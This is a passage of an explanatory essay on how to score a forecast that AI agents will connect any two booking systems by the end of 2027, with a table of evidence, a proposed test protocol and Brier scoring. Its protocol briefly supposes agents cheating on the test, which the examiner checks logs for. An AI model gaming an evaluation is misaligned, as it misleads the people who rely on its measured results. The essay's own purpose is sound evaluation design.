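Even a perfect conversion would still assume that METR's tasks resemble the work in the claim. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested this directly for office work by giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee. This is evidence of how well current models do one employer's work, but a single round of tests can't establish how fast they are improving.

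### Any two booking systems by the end of 2027

The claim that by the end of 2027 agents will connect any two booking systems on their own combines several statements, some much better supported than others.

| Part of the claim | Status in December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can operate documented services | Demonstrated in simulation | GPT-6 Astra completed 70% of difficult tasks across several services |
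| They can convert data between two supplied formats | Demonstrated on small cases | Models available in 2025 converted farm records and simple messages |
| They will manage month-long software jobs by the end of 2027 | Extrapolated | METR's recent trend reaches 167 hours in September 2027 |
| Skill at those jobs carries over to integrations | Assumed | No published test has measured both |
| They can find business rules that nobody wrote down | Assumed | Agents have worked out the rules of games, where each move shows its effect |
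| They need no engineer for access or setup | Assumed | Experimenters supplied the schemas and usually the credentials |
| The link will survive later changes | Assumed | The integration experiments did not follow an adapter over time |
| All this holds for "any two" systems | Assumed | No benchmark has sampled private booking systems |

The words "any two" need replacing before anyone can score the claim, because no number of successes could establish it, though one failure would refute it. Even if an agent linked every pair in a random sample of 20, its true success rate could be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level.

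The closest base rate comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects from start to finish, including web applications, architecture and animation. According to Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the record. An S-curve through those two points reaches about 90% in December 2027, or 56% at half the pace. These projections are only a rough guide, because two points can't determine a curve and booking systems may be easier or harder than the average freelance project.

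A version that could be scored would have these terms:

- **Systems.** By March 31, 2027, an examiner lists 100 booking systems that offer test accounts, at least half of them with no public documentation, and uses a published random method to draw 20 pairs. In five pairs, the examiner also renames fields and changes the meaning of one.
- **Agents.** Any agent available to the public on December 31, 2027 may enter, in any harness, with up to $5,000 of computing and five days per pair. Developers may tune their harnesses on other systems but not on these 20 pairs.
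- **Help.** Each agent receives credentials, the documentation an ordinary customer would get, and a simulated hotel manager who answers questions but volunteers nothing. No engineer takes part.
- **Pass.** The examiner sends 200 hidden bookings through the link, including foreign guests, children, changes and cancellations. Every one must arrive with the right room, dates and price. Over the next 30 days the examiner makes three changes to the interfaces and sends 200 more. The agent may pause the link for up to a day to repair it, but it may not record a wrong booking.
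- **Runs.** Each agent attempts every pair three times from scratch. The first attempt counts, and the other two show the spread. The examiner reads the logs for cheating, which counts as failure, and for signs that the agent had memorised a system.
- **Result.** The best agent's number of successful pairs settles the forecast by March 31, 2028. If nobody runs the test, the forecast is void.

A forecaster then assigns probabilities by judgement. In December 2026, reasonable ones might be 55% for at least 10 of the 20 pairs, 25% for at least 16, and 5% for all 20. The pace of progress is a reason for higher numbers, but the requirement for 400 correct bookings is a reason for lower ones, since misunderstanding a single rule about children's ages is enough to fail a pair.

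The Brier score, one of the measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, can grade each probability. It is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who gave 25% to "at least 16 pairs" would score 0.06 if it didn't happen and 0.56 if it did, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. On average, forecasters get their best score by stating the probability they believe.

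Forecasters also have to state their prediction before the results exist. The Princeton researchers logged theirs before the agents ran, according to MINT Research. A company selling an integration agent could likewise record its prediction before testing the agent on the 20 pairs, and a hotel could ask to see that prediction before buying.
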